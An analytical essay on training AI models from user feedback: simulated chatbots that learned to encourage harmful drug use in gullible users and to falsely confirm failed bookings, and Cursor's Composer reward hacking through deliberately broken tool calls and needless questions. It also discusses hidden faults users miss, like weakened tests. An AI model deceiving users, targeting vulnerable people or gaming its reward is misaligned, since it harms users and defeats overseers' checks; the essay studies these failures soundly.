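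In therapy conversations and answers to political questions, the chatbot earned high ratings by telling users what they wanted to hear. When it gave advice on actions, it was also rewarded for changing what users did. In Williams and colleagues' example, a transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The trained chatbot replies that one missed dose probably won't matter. The patient skips it and later tells the chatbot that they feel wonderful.

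Each conversation was scored by the average rating of its replies, so the model was rewarded for a first reply that improved the patient's later mood. Suppose patients who skip the dose rate the second reply 8 and the others rate it 6. A first reply that raises the chance of skipping from 30 to 80 percent then adds one point to the expected second rating and half a point to the average. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup is unrealistic because the simulated users who took a harmful action had a good experience.

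### Booking assistance

In this setting, the chatbot sends a request to booking software and always gets an error back. The user sees neither the request nor the error. In one conversation, a couple want a table at a rooftop restaurant for their anniversary. The reservation system is down, but the trained chatbot congratulates them on a confirmed table for two at 7:30.

The language model that rated the replies was told that the user dislikes errors, so admitting that the booking had failed tended to get a low rating. A false confirmation got a high one because the couple would discover the truth only at the restaurant, long after rating the conversation. This lie could work on any user, whereas in therapy conversations some users might welcome an honest answer.

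The chatbot also learned two less direct ways to avoid mentioning the error. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened and asked for more details. At other times it cast doubt on the plan, which works because a user who gives up on the trip never asks about the booking. For instance, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The chatbot's standing instructions stated that users can't see error messages and won't know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it, so it didn't have to work this out. A planner could use that fact to predict that a lie would succeed. But training would also produce the lie without that prediction, because replies that admitted errors scored badly. One way to separate these explanations would be to tell the trained chatbot, without training it further, that a particular user *can* see the error. If it then stopped lying,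 that would suggest the lie depended on what the user could find out.

The instructions also called for a great user experience and for errors to be handled "gracefully", which may have encouraged the chatbot to leave the error out. But they allowed it to give ticket details only from a successful request, so they didn't encourage false confirmations.

### Targeting 2 percent of users

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if harmful replies can win positive feedback from them. In the therapy setting, the gameable users had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings when it approved of their harmful plans. The other users had profiles suggesting independence, and they preferred to be told to stop.

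Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving the rest appropriate advice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a forum post with the same title as the researchers' paper, adds that gameable users received almost as much harmful behavior at 2 percent as at higher shares. The researchers argue that the number of examples probably matters more than the share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris doesn't make up 5 percent of its training data.

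Keeping only the extreme ratings may also have helped the chatbots learn to single out gullible users. Suppose a round has 2,000 conversations, 40 of them with gameable users, and the program ranks them all together by rating and keeps the top 125 and the bottom 125. If gameable users rate approval so high and refusal so low that all 40 of their conversations are kept, those conversations make up 16 percent of the 250 training examples, eight times their share of all conversations.

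A small group of users can also affect what a chatbot tells everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model spread false information.

Targeted harm is hard to detect with general tests. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the scores often barely changed. For the therapy chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users, the difference from the original model disappeared. The tests didn't include the user profiles that set off the harmful behavior.

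### A cue or a prediction

Williams and colleagues' follow-up experiments show that a chatbot may not need to understand how users will react in order to flatter the gullible ones and be honest with everyone else. In one experiment, half the users were gullible, and their profiles differed from the others' only in favorite color. A gullible user's profile might mention a lucky red armband, and another user's might mention a blue stress ball kept at work. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans in people who liked red.

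A language model's general knowledge wouldn't suggest that people who like red want approval for smoking, so the chatbot must have learned the connection from the ratings. A reinforced link between the word "red" and an approving reply is enough to explain the result. The experiment gives no reason to think the chatbot also learned to *expect* people who like red to approve of such replies and chose its replies accordingly, though it may have.

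The chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster when colors marked the gullible users than when descriptions of their gullibility did. If it had been choosing replies by predicting how people would react, the descriptions should have given it an early advantage, since gullible people are presumably easier to win over. Williams and colleagues suggest that the descriptions instead made the safety-trained model more careful at first. The slower learning is weak evidence against planning, because a planner with the same safety training might also have hesitated.

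In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking with them. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others. Suppose an approving reply gains *a* rating points with a gameable user and loses *b* with anyone else. When the chatbot is unsure which kind of user it has, approving raises its expected rating whenever *p* · *a* > (1 − *p*) · *b*, where *p* is the chance that the user is gameable. A model that plans could calculate this, but one trained by reinforcement could end up with the same habit because training averages over many users. Taking more risks when gameable users are common would therefore not show that a chatbot plans.

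### What the chatbot wrote in a hidden scratchpad

The researchers also gave a trained therapy chatbot a scratchpad, a space hidden from the user where it could write out its reasoning before replying. They tested it on Pedro, a man addicted to methamphetamine who wants a small dose to get through the week, and varied the character traits in his profile. The chatbot planned to warn him and suggest alternatives when the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, but told him to take the drug when the profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot.

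In the second case, the chatbot wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy." This sentence names a goal and predicts how Pedro will respond, so it looks like planning over users, but the therapy training scored a single reply and didn't reward return visits. The chatbot may have somehow picked up this goal anyway, or it may have written a plausible motive for a manipulative therapist, which a language model could have learned from other text.

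Such open statements of manipulation were rare. The chatbot nearly always claimed that the harmful advice was good for the user, which Williams and colleagues call "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). They tested the limits of this reasoning with a user who had always opposed drugs and asked whether he should take methamphetamine. According to his profile, thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. The chatbot recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. In one it wrote that the doctors were wrong, and in another it misread the profile and wrote that he would die *without* the drug.

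These answers fit a reinforced response to the word "dependent" better than a careful prediction of how the man would react. Gameable users in training wanted approval for things they already felt like doing, but he was reluctant, which gave a chatbot that predicted his reaction some reason to hold back. Still, according to his profile, he also treated the therapist's words as absolute truth, so such a chatbot might have predicted that it could persuade him.

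The scratchpad can't settle the question, partly because the chatbot never used one in training. Its reasoning was vague until the researchers wrote a prompt with repeated demands for the deeper motive behind each goal, and those demands may have led it to make motives up. Earlier research has also found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

The scratchpad can change the behavior it is supposed to explain. The trained booking chatbot typically invented a successful booking when it had no scratchpad. When given one, it stopped inventing bookings but left out the error, writing in the scratchpad that "mentioning the error is not helpful". That reasoning therefore can't explain why it invented bookings without the scratchpad.

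### Two remedies that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a company that relied on those tests might conclude it had solved the problem.

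They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a long list of ethical principles and one that turned rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked reliably.

In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to falsely claim success, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll's talk about the experiment, describes a user who wants tickets to an international film festival. The chatbot warns that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggests starting with a shorter film. The filter's instructions gave hidden errors as an example of deception, but it still let many such replies through.

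The chatbot's switch from lying to discouragement happened between training runs. The researchers retrained it with the filter in place, and discouragement was a well-rated behavior that the filter didn't catch. A consequentialist agent might also make this switch when lying stopped working, but nothing suggests that a finished chatbot noticed its lies failing and looked for another method.

The filter failed differently in therapy talk, where it recognized most of the harmful replies. By the end of training it was rejecting almost all of the chatbot's conversations, yet the chatbot kept producing harmful ones. The researchers suggest that the chatbot learned from the conversations the filter allowed, where slightly more approving replies still got higher ratings, and extended this pattern to replies far worse than any it had trained on. If this is right, removing every clearly harmful example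 from the training data is not enough to prevent harmful replies.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

The simulated users rewarded harmful replies because the researchers prompted them to. For example, the model that rated replies as a gullible overspender was told that this person wanted approval for overspending. The experiment shows what training does with such ratings, but it doesn't estimate how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues reply that even a small minority would be enough to teach a model to give harmful replies. They didn't test real users because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

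Real people also don't divide neatly into two types. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority and urgency changed how readily people complied, even on comparable tasks, which suggests that susceptibility depends partly on the situation. If so, a fixed profile would be a less reliable cue than in the simulation, but more people might be gameable at some point.

The experiment also provides little evidence about long-term planning. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two steps. They found similar harmful behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also small compared with today's leading models.

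### Later work on training for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between two versions of each. The simpler of two training methods taught the models to imitate whichever version the majority preferred. The other method, called text feedback, also trained them to predict what each member of the audience would think of the two versions.

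GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
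| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But several of the increases were small. For Llama, misrepresentation rose by about three pitches out of the 1,024 tested. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, populism and misrepresentation still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't.

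Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch, in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. Simulated customers preferred it at almost exactly the same rate, so at least some of what the model learned from the simulation also worked on humans. Misrepresentation became only 0.3 percentage points more common, so it can't account for much of the gain. Most of the improvement probably came from better or more appealing writing.

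Text feedback trains a model to predict people's thoughts, which brings it closer to having a model of its users. On average, text feedback won slightly more often than the simpler method, and the two had similar effects on harm. But a model that can predict an audience's thoughts doesn't necessarily use those predictions when it writes. The extra training may simply have taught it more about what makes a good pitch.

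Neither experiment trained a model on real users' reactions. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications, which might make the harmful behavior less rewarding. This would help less if people gave their feedback before discovering the fabrication.

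## Cursor's coding models, trained on what programmers do with the output

Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, has trained language models on the reactions of real programmers and given them the retrained models within hours. The simulated users who taught chatbots to encourage drug use, by contrast, did so because researchers had prompted them to. Cursor began with Tab, which suggests the next edit while someone types, and went on to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. The performance figures for both come from the company. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

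### When a suggestion is worth showing

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next change to the code. If it shows the prediction, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the programmer's next change can't be predicted from the code, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

In 2022, Parth Thakkar described the separate filter that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used to decide which suggestions to show. The filter turned 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score, and Copilot withheld any suggestion that scored below 15 percent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If they are right, the filter was a small, explicit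 user model.

Cursor built no such filter. It trained Tab itself to avoid bad suggestions, using reinforcement learning on what users accepted and rejected. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues published in September 2025, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

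0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward exactly when *p* is above 25 percent. The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10 percent chance.

The same calculation works for any pair of rewards. If acceptance gives a reward of *a* and rejection a penalty of *b*, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward when *p* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). Cursor could make Tab more cautious by raising the penalty or lowering the reward for acceptance, but doubling both would not change the threshold. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

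### How training finds the threshold

Training works without a value for *p*. At first, the model shows suggestions somewhat at random, and the training program makes rewarded choices more likely and penalized ones less likely. If users accept four out of ten suggestions in one kind of situation, the total reward for those ten is 4 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25, or +1.5, so training makes the model more likely to show a suggestion there. If they accept only one in ten, the total is −1.5, and training makes the model more likely to show nothing.

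After enough of these adjustments, the model shows suggestions roughly when the chance that the user will accept them exceeds 25 percent. A system that estimated this chance for each suggestion and applied the same threshold would do the same, so the model behaves *as if* it made such estimates. Jackson and colleagues presume that Tab represents the probability internally, or at least whether it exceeds 25 percent, but they left that "up to the optimizer" and don't report checking.

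A rule based on cues would also fit. Tab might have learned to show nothing just after someone deletes a line, because people rarely accepted suggestions then. Even if Tab contains an estimate of *p*, that would be a very narrow user model, covering one keypress in response to one suggestion but not why the programmer accepts or what they do afterwards.

An engineer could raise the threshold of a filter like Copilot's from 15 to 30 percent by changing one number. Making the same change to Tab would require more training, because its threshold is spread through the model's parameters, or weights.

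### Fewer suggestions, more of them accepted

The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Jackson and colleagues don't give the old model's acceptance rate, but if it was 30 percent, then for every 100 suggestions users saw before, they would now see 79 and accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

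So users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the model mostly stopped showing ones they would have rejected. Withholding 21 percent of suggestions would by itself raise the accept rate by 27 percent if users would have rejected every one withheld. Tab may also have written better suggestions while dropping a few that people would have accepted, and the two published figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

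This is a fairly benign form of steering. A programmer who sees fewer useless suggestions gets interrupted less, and the company's metric rises. But the reward is based on acceptance, and people also accept code because it looks right, or because fixing a mediocre suggestion takes less effort than writing the code from scratch.

### Why the data must be fresh

Tab's training uses the policy gradient theorem, which tells the program how to adjust a model from samples of its own behavior:

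∇*J* = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)]

Here *J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model does, and π is the model's probability of doing it. ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights. The average E has to cover actions by the *current* model. After each update, the existing records describe the previous model, so Cursor has to release the new one to users to collect more. In 2025, each round of release and data collection took one and a half to two hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so even a short round produced plenty of data.

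Others can build such a loop with modest changes to existing software. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes one for Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The modified plugin reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes other edits or lets ten seconds pass. If someone reads a long suggestion for fifteen seconds and then accepts it, the plugin has already reported a rejection. Training on these reports favors suggestions that people can judge quickly, even if nobody intended it to.

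### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer can read and edit files, run commands and search the web, and it may take dozens of steps to finish a single task. It learns mainly in simulated coding sessions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the training program gives the model a problem, runs several attempts, and adjusts the weights according to how good the solutions are.

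These simulations reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, call modeling the user the greatest difficulty. They note that other researchers are training models to simulate users, but such models bring errors of their own. Training on real users avoids these errors, because the company measures people's reactions instead of predicting them. In March 2026, they described the following cycle:

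1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the small units of text that language models process, from users' interactions with the current version of Composer, and converts users' reactions into rewards.
2. The training program calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
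4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and its users supply data for the next cycle.

The cycle takes about five hours. The first two steps are an inner loop, and the third adds a simple outer loop that accepts or rejects the result. One of the tests is CursorBench, a collection of tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. It can detect when a model has become worse at programming, but not when it has picked up a habit that pleases users without harming its performance on those tasks.

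Live training supplements the simulations. In a podcast, Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explained that a simulation can try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. A real request gets one attempt, so it is much harder to tell from the reward what the model did right. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, added that the model has to be good before live training begins, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give feedback on it. He described the signals as showing whether a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. The interviewer asked what reward the company used but got no answer.

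### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested live training on an earlier model, Composer 1.5. The test ran behind Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user, and Jackson and colleagues report three results:

| Metric | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These are large changes by Bing's standards. But Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error, and the winner's curse applies if they chose their best result.

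Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain how Cursor measures what programmers do with the agent's output when it tests changes to the software around its models. Cursor calculates what fraction of the agent's code remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. It also uses a separate language model to read users' replies and judge whether they were satisfied. Cursor treats pasting in an error report as a bad sign and moving on to the next feature as strong evidence that the agent did its job.

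Cursor hasn't said whether Composer's reward uses the same measures as the A/B test. If it does, the test is weaker evidence that the code improved, because training would already have targeted what the test measured. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o had the same problem.

### Broken tool calls

Composer's training also produced reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward in ways the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests Composer uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

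It may seem odd that a model could learn a behavior from examples that the program had thrown away. A small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose a successful task earns +1 and a failed one −1, and a valid call leads to success with probability *s*. Let *q* be the probability that the model makes a valid call and 1 − *q* the probability that it makes a broken one. Under the policy gradient rule, the average push toward valid calls is

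*q*(1 − *q*)(2*s* − 1)

when the program discards the broken ones. On tasks with less than an even chance of success, this is negative. Each failure makes a valid call less likely the next time, and because the probabilities have to add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. No broken call ever needs to earn a reward.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call receives a reward of −1, the push toward valid calls becomes *q*(1 − *q*) · 2*s*, which is never negative. For a task with a 20 percent chance of success, the factor changes from 2*s* − 1 = −0.6 to 2*s* = +0.4, so failures no longer train the model to make broken calls.

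This hack exploited the data pipeline. The example never reached the training program, so it made no difference whether the programmer was furious or hadn't noticed. The model only had to tell hard tasks from easy ones and didn't have to predict how anyone would react. It could have recognized hard tasks from cues such as a long error message or an unfamiliar programming language.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that it would escape a negative reward if it "deliberately" broke a call. That wording suggests that the model knew about the discarding rule and acted on it. Their published evidence is that broken calls clustered on tasks likely to fail, and the calculation explains this pattern without any such knowledge. Composer writes out reasoning as it works, so Cursor may have records in which the model mentions the rule, but these would be no more conclusive than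 the therapy chatbot's scratchpad.

### Questions in place of risky edits

In the second case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made. The model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

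Tab's arithmetic helps to explain the problem. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 0.75, an edit that the user throws out costs 0.25, and a question earns 0. Composer should then ask whenever the chance that the user keeps the edit is below 25 percent. For Tab, showing nothing really does cost the user almost nothing. A question interrupts the user and delays the work, so a reward of 0 makes it too cheap. If each question cost 0.1, editing would beat asking at any chance above 15 percent. (A fuller version would also credit a question for making the next edit better.)

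Asking more questions can also improve the metrics. Suppose Composer makes 100 edits, 70 easy and 30 risky, and users keep 90 percent of the easy ones and half of the risky ones, or 78 in total. If Composer replaces ten of the risky edits with questions, users keep 73 of the remaining 90, or 81 percent. The persistence rate has risen by about 4 percent in relative terms, more than in Cursor's A/B test, although the code is no better. There is no sign that this produced Cursor's result, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the test came before or after the fix, or how often each version edited.

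This too was mainly an exploit of Cursor's training system, because the fault lay in the reward function. Unlike a broken call, though, it worked through the user, who had to read the question and answer it. It didn't need to deceive anyone, because an unnecessary question looks conscientious. The reward didn't account for the user's effort in answering.

It also came closer to requiring a prediction about people. Whether an edit is risky depends partly on whether the code works and partly on whether this programmer will want it. A model could decide when to ask by estimating the user's reaction, but it would behave in much the same way if it had only learned to ask about vague requests and large changes.

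Composer's training penalized some risky edits but never penalized questions, which is enough to make questions more common. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer asked questions "recognizing that it wouldn't get punished for code it didn't write," but the behavior doesn't show that Composer recognized this.

Cassano used similar language on the podcast, saying that models sometimes realize they are in a fake environment and try tricks they have learned earn more reward there. If a model behaves differently in simulations and in production, it must be responding to something that differs between them. That is better evidence that the model can tell them apart than Jackson and colleagues give for either hack, but it doesn't show that the model has a concept of being in training.

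### Faults that programmers can't see

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report." They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

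That is true, but reward hacking arises when the reward *doesn't* capture what users want. Users also play a rather small part in their own examples. Cursor noticed the excess questions through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how anyone found the broken calls. Monitoring works in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature missing from a codebase. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring tools.

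Users are good at catching faults that get in their way, such as a crash or a missing edit, but much worse at noticing when an agent suppresses an error message without fixing its cause, weakens a test until it passes, or leaves a security hole. The code appears to work, so the user keeps it and moves on to the next feature, which Heule and Katz treat as strong evidence of success. Both of Cursor's measures of quality would then reward the hidden fault. The simulated booking assistant's lies about failed reservations went unpunished for the same reason.

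Suppose, for illustration, that a real repair appears to work 80 percent of the time and a shortcut that hides the error appears to work 95 percent of the time. Training on users' reactions then favors the shortcut unless users discover at least about 16 percent of the hidden faults before the reward is calculated, because 0.95 × (1 − 0.16) is about 0.80. A fault that surfaces a month later is too late to count in a five-hour training cycle, unless the company goes back and corrects the reward.

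Some users also notice more than others. Cursor has explored tailoring Composer to particular organizations by training on their interactions. If a team accepts any code that runs, its feedback would reward shortcuts that a team reviewing every line would penalize, and its members would be the least likely to notice that the model was taking them.

Real users are still a useful check. They try far more kinds of work than a test suite covers, and they complain when the agent wastes their time. But their complaints help remove only the hacks they notice, and training can keep strengthening the others.

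### Feedback after hours of work

In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and users to return only every few hours or less often. They think this rarer feedback will be "crisper", because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was trying to shorten its training cycle for now, but would eventually have to lengthen it as tasks grew longer.

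It also becomes harder to work out which actions affected the outcome, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions before the user returns, about half of such tasks succeed, and one early action lowers the chance of success by two percentage points. A simple comparison would need about 5,000 tasks with the action and 5,000 without it to detect that effect at two standard errors. If the company had feedback on every edit, and users objected to that edit directly, it might have learned the same thing from a few hundred reactions.

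Cursor met this problem while training Composer 2.5, whose attempts could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model called a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of valid calls, the final reward hardly changed. Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and measured how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This makes the feedback precise again, but the company decides what the hint encourages, so more of the steering comes from its employees and less from users' reactions.

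Longer tasks also change what the reward can reinforce. A user's reaction to one edit can reinforce only that edit and how the model presents it, but when a user returns after three hours, the reward covers everything the model did in that time, including early choices that help only at the end. Those choices may be useful, such as writing tests before changing the code. They may also make the result easier to approve than to check, such as spreading a change over so many files that nobody reads them all. The user sees less of the work but can try out a finished program more easily than a fragment, and running it will reveal some faults that would have gone unnoticed in a single edit.

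A longer horizon makes training more likely to favor a model that can anticipate what the user will look at, but it doesn't turn reinforced behavior into planning.

### Training after Composer 1.5

Cursor's later announcements emphasize simulation more. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. It credits the model's improvement to larger-scale training, more complex environments and new methods such as the hints, and does not mention live training.

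Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, came out in July 2026. Its training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor's records of how users and agents worked with code. A model can learn a lot about programmers from such records, including what they tend to accept and undo. But the people in them were reacting to earlier models, so the records can't show how anyone would respond to something only the new model does.

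## Language-model agents that rewrite YouTube's recommender and read the test results

Cursor used programmers' reactions to change the weights of its coding models. At YouTube, a language model instead reads the results of live experiments as text, then rewrites the software that ranks videos. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that propose changes to the ranking code, train the changed models, test them on viewers and use the results to choose the next changes. The agents' instructions name the metrics to raise, and one agent can query records of what viewers did. The agents therefore have a goal and information about people, which are the main things they need to plan over users' responses.

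### A ranking model inside a search for better ranking models

YouTube's ranking model orders the recommended videos on the page where people watch. Like the long-run recommenders, it learns a value function from a reward, which here combines several things viewers do during a session. Wang and colleagues call this a proxy reward because Google ultimately wants long-term satisfaction, which it can't observe directly. The business metrics that stand in for satisfaction are noisy and take days or weeks to respond.

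This creates a problem with two levels. At the lower level, an ordinary training program looks for the best weights θ for the ranking model:

θ\*(Φ) = the θ that minimizes the loss *L*(*D*; θ, Φ)

Here *D* is the logged data, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the reward. Φ is everything the training program takes as given, including the rule for adjusting the weights (the optimizer), the structure of the network and the definition of the reward. At the upper level, somebody has to choose Φ:

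Φ\* = the Φ that maximizes *M*(θ\*(Φ)), within limits on costs such as training

*M* stands for the business metrics, which Google can measure only after the trained model has gone live.

Suppose the reward counts only clicks. The ranking model may learn to predict clicks very well while viewers click on misleading titles and leave after ten seconds. Nothing at the lower level would show this as a failure. At the upper level, an engineer could change the reward to count a click only if the viewer watches for several minutes, train a new model, and compare it with the old one in an A/B test.

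The agents now do much of the upper-level work that engineers used to do by hand. The upper level is an outer loop, like the one in the simulated news service. That loop just copied the most accurate recommenders, while in this one a language model reads the past results and decides what to try next.

### Two agents and a shared journal

The software inserts an experiment journal into each agent's prompt. The journal records the configurations tried so far, their offline scores and, for those tested live, their effects on the business metrics.

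The offline agent proposes changes. It has one run a day but wakes every five minutes to start training jobs, query the latest user data or score finished candidates. Its instructions are to minimize an offline metric while maximizing a list of online metrics "in order of importance". The published prompt has placeholders in place of their names. For each proposal, the agent writes a change to the current configuration and briefly explains why the change could help. A typical change affects about ten lines of a model definition that is about a thousand lines long.

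Wang and colleagues divide this work among three "personas", which are versions of the prompt with different specialties and tools. One changes the optimizer and another changes the network's structure, and both compare candidates by their loss. The third changes the reward, which also changes what the loss measures, so it can't compare candidates this way. For example, a model trained on clicks alone has a lower loss than one trained on clicks and satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict. The third persona instead uses other scores, such as how well the model's predictions correlate with long watches.

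The online agent decides which candidates to try on real viewers. Once a day it goes through these steps:

1. It ranks the candidates in the journal by how much it expects them to raise the business metrics, and selects the top few.
2. It trains any selected candidate that isn't already in a live test.
3. It assigns some of YouTube's traffic to the new models.
4. It collects the business metrics and writes them into the journal.
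5. It shuts down experiments whose candidates have dropped out of the top few.

The online agent's prompt also contains guardrails, such as a rule that a certain metric may not rise by more than 1 percent. Because these guardrails are instructions to a language model, they work only if the model follows them or an engineer notices that it hasn't.

According to Wang and colleagues, engineers are needed only to give the offline agent an initial research idea and to review the metrics that the online agent has collected. Somebody also has to choose the metrics, rank them and set the limits beforehand, and those choices determine which way the agents steer.

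### About a hundred experiments a week

The agents produced several changes that Google launched. The table shows four of them, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The first metric covers YouTube as a whole and the second covers the part of the site where the change went live:

| Change | YouTube-wide metric | Local metric |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
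| New network structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| New reward function | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned reward settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

The old reward added two factors and multiplied the sum by a third expression. The agent multiplied the result by a new factor that reflects whether the viewer is actively engaging with content on the site. The agent did the retuning in a separate two-week search over four settings. Engineers had searched for several months without finding settings that improved both metrics.

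These gains are small, but so are most gains on a mature product. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64 percent of engineers' manual launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73 percent on the local one. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they remeasured the gains after choosing the winners, so the winner's curse may have inflated the reported gains.

The agents' clearest advantage is volume. They run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 under the manual process, and each experiment takes no engineering time. The paper doesn't separate live tests from offline training runs in this count. Using the language model cost about $20,000 over six months. If the agents ran 100 experiments a week throughout, that is less than $8 per experiment, excluding the computing cost of training each candidate, which is the same whether an agent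 or an engineer proposes it.

It is harder to tell whether viewers benefited. Wang and colleagues present the new reward as better aligned with long-term satisfaction, but the published evidence is a rise in two business metrics that the paper doesn't name. A reward for active engagement could favor videos that people value or videos that keep them on the site longer than they intended.

### Where the user model is

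Several parts of the system contain information about viewers. The ranking model has the most detail on individuals because it estimates how much reward a list of videos will bring from a particular viewer, though it doesn't represent why.

The reward persona works with general claims about viewers. It writes and runs database queries on users' logs and gets the results back in its prompt. In one example from Wang and colleagues, it hypothesized that "videos that are shared yield higher watch time" and supported this by comparing average watch times for shared and unshared videos. Such a finding is a small user model in words and numbers that an engineer can read. Gemini presumably also draws on general knowledge about people from its training text, which is much harder to inspect.

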